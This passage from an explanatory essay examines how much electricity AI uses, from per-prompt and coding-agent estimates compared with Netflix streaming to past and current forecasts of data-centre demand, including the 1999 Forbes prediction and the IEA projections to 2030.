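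The comparison is also uneven because the 77 Wh includes the viewer's device, while Altman's figure presumably covers only OpenAI's servers. One prompt uses about as much data-centre electricity as five minutes of Netflix, based on the roughly 4 Wh that Kamiya assigned to data centres. The 16-second figure is more useful for adding up the electricity used in an evening, and the five-minute figure for thinking about data centres.

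Castro had the updated figures but seems to have mixed two of them. Citing Carbon Brief, he wrote that half an hour of Netflix is like driving "between 10 and 100 yards". Kamiya's Carbon Brief article gives 100 metres for the world's average electricity and 10 metres for France, where about 90% of electricity comes from low-carbon sources. The original half-hour claim used a world average, so only the 100 metres is a fair comparison. Castro's lower value makes the original driving distance look nearly 700 times too high instead of about 70.

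Defenders of AI have also used outdated figures that worked against their own case. In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, the blogger Andy Masley argued that people need not worry about their own chatbot use, and he later added a note that newer estimates were about a tenth of the one he had used. His conclusion did not depend on the lower estimate, since ten queries a day at 3 Wh each would be about 0.1% of the household energy use that Ostrovsky gives.

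### Reasoning, video and agents

None of these comparisons covers the more energy-intensive tasks people now use AI for. The table gives Bahi's central estimates and ranges, converted to Netflix viewing at Kamiya's 77 Wh per hour. As in Willison's comparison, only the Netflix figures include the energy used by the user's device.

| Task | Central estimate | Range | Equivalent Netflix viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
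| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | 16 seconds |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh | 4 minutes |
| One short generated video | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 Wh | 1.6 hours |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh | 2 hours |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 1,200–5,900 Wh | 28 hours |

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. Nine of the ten estimates behind Bahi's 4.7 Wh come from a single modelling study, but direct measurements also show high energy use. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) measured the electricity used by downloadable models on AIME, a mathematics competition. Among models that scored above 80%, each correct answer took 1.5 to 50 Wh of GPU electricity, depending on the model and hardware. AIME problems are hard, so these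 figures are a poor guide to the energy used by everyday questions.

In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) modelled services that generate video clips from text prompts. They estimated that an average clip uses 24.4 Wh of GPU electricity, or about 100 Wh when idle chips, cooling, training and storage are included. By the larger estimate, generating one clip uses more electricity than watching Netflix for an hour. They also cite streaming, but as a reminder that using less energy per unit does not necessarily mean a smaller total footprint.

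Agents, which carry out a task through many steps and calls to other software, are the hardest to estimate. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured an agent that handled its steps one after another and found it used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully busy server. This was partly because the chips sat idle while the agent waited for the other software. Energy per token therefore has the same weakness as kWh per gigabyte, because a value from one setting can be badly wrong in another.

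Bahi's agent figures rely on this kind of conversion. They come from two people who multiplied the tokens in their own usage logs by an assumed energy per token. Much of the uncertainty is about text that an agent has already processed and reads again at each step. No company has published how much energy this rereading takes, so one of the two, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, tried values from 1% to 25% of the energy needed for new text. In Bahi's example of a day's use, one agent task accounts for 85% of the electricity, and the rest goes to 20 short answers, three reasoning answers, a long document and two images.

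## Whether the episode is a guide to forecasts of AI's total electricity demand

The half-hour figure described the present, so Koomey and Kamiya could show within four months that it was wrong. Nobody can check a forecast of AI's total electricity demand that way. Future demand depends on how many people will use AI, what they will use it for and how fast chips and software improve, and a figure for one use in one year doesn't measure any of these.

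If a unit figure is 90 times too high, a forecast built on it is 90 times too high in every year, and correcting the figure fixes the forecast. But an error in the growth rate makes the forecast less accurate each year. Between 2010 and 2018, the electricity used by the world's data centres grew by about 0.7% a year, which would double demand in about 95 years. In 2025 it grew by 17%, which would double demand in less than four and a half years.

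### The forecast of 1999

The *Forbes* article that opens Castro's history is a closer precedent than the half-hour figure, because it was a forecast. Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote it in May 1999 under the headline "Dig more coal — the PCs are coming". They claimed that ordering a book online burned a lump of coal somewhere in America, and they predicted that the "digital-Internet economy" would use half the grid's output within a decade.

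The forecast that computers would use half of US electricity started from a figure that was far too high. It was based on computers and related equipment using about 13% at the time, while Koomey and other researchers found about 3%. Going from 13% to half required nearly fourfold growth. The same growth from 3% would have ended at about 12%, so much of the error was in the starting figure. The predicted growth also didn't happen. Castro cites an IEA estimate from 2023 that data centres and data networks each used about 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity.

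Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, revived the story in 2025 as a warning about AI. He argued that people in authority had believed the 1999 claims, that companies had built power plants nobody needed, and that investors had paid for them. This is a good reason to be careful about building power plants on the strength of a forecast, but it is weaker evidence about how much electricity AI will use. Castro's historical examples were all predictions that turned out too high, and a fair test of forecasters should also include those that turned out too low.

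### Netflix, Google and the 29.3 TWh scenario

The climate analyst Ketan Joshi objects to using Netflix as a precedent at all. Netflix's energy use barely grew between 2021 and 2024, while that of Google, Meta and Microsoft rose by 71% to 119%. These totals cover everything the companies do, including Google's YouTube, so they don't isolate AI. But the comparison still counts against expecting AI to follow the same path as streaming, because the three larger companies' energy use rose steeply despite any efficiency gains.

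Joshi's numbers also help test the forecast Castro singled out. In October 2023 de Vries extrapolated from his estimate for one chatbot exchange to a worst case in which Google's AI would use 29.3 TWh a year, about as much as Ireland. Castro replied that all of Google had used only 21.8 TWh in 2022. Machine learning had also stayed at 10 to 15% of Google's energy use from 2019 to 2021, even as it grew to 70 to 80% of the company's computing.

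Google's total soon passed 29.3 TWh. Its data centres used about 3 TWh more in 2022 than in 2021, which puts the company's 2021 total at roughly 19 TWh. A rise of 71% from that level, the bottom of Joshi's range, gives about 32 TWh for 2024.

That doesn't confirm the scenario, which was about AI alone. If AI's share of Google's electricity use was still 15%, as in 2021, it would have used about 5 of the company's 32 TWh in 2024. Reaching the scenario's 29.3 TWh would have taken more than 90% of the total. AI's share has probably risen since 2021, which was before ChatGPT existed, but the increase can't be calculated from the company total.

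De Vries reached 29.3 TWh by imagining AI answering Google's searches. In April 2026 the IEA calculated that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, or under 1% of data centres' electricity use. Better efficiency has made it implausible that AI search would lead to high electricity demand, but AI companies have since found uses that need far more electricity than a search.

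### Cost and performance

Castro gave several reasons to expect high forecasts to be wrong, including cost. De Vries had acknowledged that his scenario would require $100 billion of chips, plus billions more to run them, and Castro thought even large technology companies could not sustain that spending.

Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, an average of over $80 billion each, and the IEA expected that to rise by another 75% in 2026. Some of that money pays for buildings and other equipment, so the total isn't directly comparable with $100 billion of chips. But it shows that a cost of $100 billion was a poor reason to call the scenario impractical.

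Castro's underlying argument, that no company will keep selling computing for less than it costs, is still sound. According to the IEA, major AI providers reported a fivefold increase in revenue over a year, but investment in data centres has outgrown what companies can fund themselves. Further growth depends on lenders and shareholders, and would slow if they came to doubt the returns. So cost could still limit AI's electricity use, though at a much higher level than Castro had in mind.

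Castro also expected performance gains to slow. Models in early 2024 already scored so well on many benchmarks that he saw less room for improvement, and he thought many developers would focus on making their models cheaper to run instead. Models did become cheaper to run, but their performance also kept improving, which made new uses possible. The IEA found that video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text generation. Castro had treated performance and efficiency as competing goals and had not accounted for better performance increasing demand.

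### The efficiency record

His best evidence came from data centres between 2010 and 2018. The number of computing instances, a measure of how much work data centres do, rose by 550% and storage capacity by 2,400%, while electricity use rose by only 6%.

Between 2010 and 2018, computing rose by 550%, to 6.5 times its 2010 level, while total electricity use rose by 6%. Electricity use per instance therefore fell to about 16% of its 2010 level (1.06 ÷ 6.5). Computing grew by about 26% a year and electricity use per instance fell by about 20% a year, so the two almost cancelled out (1.26 × 0.80 is about 1) and the total hardly changed. Had computing grown by 40% a year with the same efficiency gains, electricity use would have more than doubled over the eight years.

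Since 2018 demand has outrun efficiency.

| Period | Rise in data-centre electricity | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 | 6% | 0.7% |
| 2018–2025 | about 145% | about 14% |
| 2025 alone | 17% | 17% |
| 2025–2030, IEA projection | about 96% | about 14% |

The second row compares the IEA's estimates of 198 TWh for 2018 and 485 TWh for 2025, and some of that rise may come from changes in the agency's methods. The 17% is more reliable because it compares one year with the next. World electricity use grew by only 3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026).

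AI shows the same pattern more sharply. The IEA reported that the energy used per AI task had fallen at least tenfold each year, a rate it called unprecedented in energy history. Yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If the tenfold gain applied to everything those centres did, they did about 15 times as much work, measured in the kind of tasks they ran before. The number of active users only tripled. Heavier use per person, more demanding tasks and the training of new models presumably account for the rest, though nobody has published how much each contributed.

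This looks like the rebound effect that The Shift Project's working group warned about in *Lean ICT*. The data can't prove that efficiency gains drove the growth, because people might have taken up AI nearly as fast if efficiency had improved more slowly. For total demand, the cause matters less than the fact that electricity use rose steeply while energy per task fell steeply.

In his 2020 commentary for the IEA, Kamiya warned that efficiency gains might not keep pace with new demand, including demand from machine learning. He and Koomey, the two people who did most to correct the streaming claim, also reviewed drafts of the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the April 2026 report that contains the new figures. Their review doesn't necessarily mean that they endorse its estimates.

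Castro also argued from substitution, citing research that AI emits about 0.95 g of CO2e in writing a page of text, against 27 g from the laptop a person would use for the same job. He acknowledged that people might produce more text. Even if AI saves energy elsewhere, that doesn't reduce the load on the grid that supplies the data centre. The IEA found that well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% of the energy that final users consume worldwide by 2035, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. It also found that economic growth driven by AI could add 1 to 4% to global energy demand.

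### The outlook to 2030

In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, and that electricity use at AI-focused sites would triple. Its central projection was close to the one it had made a year earlier. Growth in 2025 had matched that earlier projection, which is only one year of evidence but more than the *Forbes* forecast ever had.

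In November the agency published its annual *World Energy Outlook*. Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026) gives the new projection as roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030. It comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which includes measures governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force. The difference from 950 TWh may be just rounding, and Evans (2026), in *IEA*, wrote that the outlook's main scenarios had changed little in a year.

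The building plans have grown faster than the projection. According to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), an account of the outlook on a Chinese finance site, fewer than 100 large AI projects would need 50 gigawatts, about as much as the United Kingdom's peak demand. If they ran at full power all year, they would use about 440 TWh, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. Data centres rarely run at full power, and some of these projects may never open. But the agency has been following 93 AI sites by satellite and found that data-centre capacity had grown tenfold in two years, which is evidence of construction and not just of announcements.

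According to the same article, the IEA expects data centres' emissions to rise 70% by 2030, mainly from gas and coal plants. In April the agency had projected emissions of around 350 million tonnes in 2035. The Shift Project attributed more than 300 million tonnes to online video alone in 2018, though most of that came from networks, which the IEA's figure excludes.

The Shift Project has since revised its model of data centres, and its 2025 work on AI covers infrastructure rather than the footprint of one use. Its disputed value for network electricity is not an input to estimates of future data-centre demand. But its old figure of about 500 TWh for data centres was high, since by the IEA's count they still used slightly less than that in 2025.

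### Small shares, bottlenecks and speculative projects

People who doubt the alarm about AI's electricity use no longer have to deny that this use is growing. In April 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the Center for Data Innovation's parent body, published *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*. The think tank accepts that AI raises power demand but notes that data centres will account for less than 10% of the growth in world electricity use between 2024 and 2030. Industry, air conditioning, electric vehicles and the electrification of buildings will add far more.

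The IEA's other figures support this. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives the agency's figures for world electricity use as 28,200 TWh in 2025 and 33,600 TWh in 2030. Data centres' share would rise from 1.7% to 2.8%, and they would account for about 9% of the growth. Even after doubling, their use would be far less than the half of the grid that *Forbes* predicted for the digital economy.

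Data centres can use a small share of the world's electricity but a large share of a region's. They cluster, and developers build them quickly, so the IEA expects them to require new local power plants and grid connections. 金融界 reports that in some fast-growing markets, the planned projects would need more power than the area now uses at its peak.

Supply shortages are a more direct reason to doubt the highest forecasts. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last at least until the end of 2027, and AI companies are also competing for gas turbines, transformers and grid connections. The IEA concluded that these shortages had made the more aggressive scenarios less likely in the near term. But shortages delay growth without removing the demand behind it. The agency thought that investment in relieving them, together with energy-intensive new uses of AI, could push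 electricity use above its central projection after 2030.

Plans also overstate what companies will build. ITIF points out that widely quoted figures for data centres' share of new demand often come from queues for grid connections, and that developers file speculative applications or apply for the same project in several places. The IEA agrees that not all projects will go ahead. Of the US data-centre projects that plan their own gas-fired power, only about a fifth had started clearing land or building. This undermines forecasts that add up applications, but doesn't affect the 17% rise in 2025, which was electricity data centres had already used.

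ITIF goes further and argues that electricity use is a problem only if it leads to a specific harm, such as higher bills or a less reliable grid. It wants the US government to develop measures of energy per unit of work, to show whether a data centre that uses more power is also doing more work. Such measures would help buyers compare AI systems, but a grid operator needs to know total electricity use. AI did extremely well on energy per unit of work in 2025, but electricity use at AI-focused sites still rose by half that year.

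An inflated forecast can cause one of the harms on ITIF's list, higher household bills. In some regions utilities pay power generators a reservation fee based on expected demand, so a high forecast for AI can raise bills before anyone has built the data centres. A forecast that is too low also causes problems, because grids and power plants take much longer to build than data centres.
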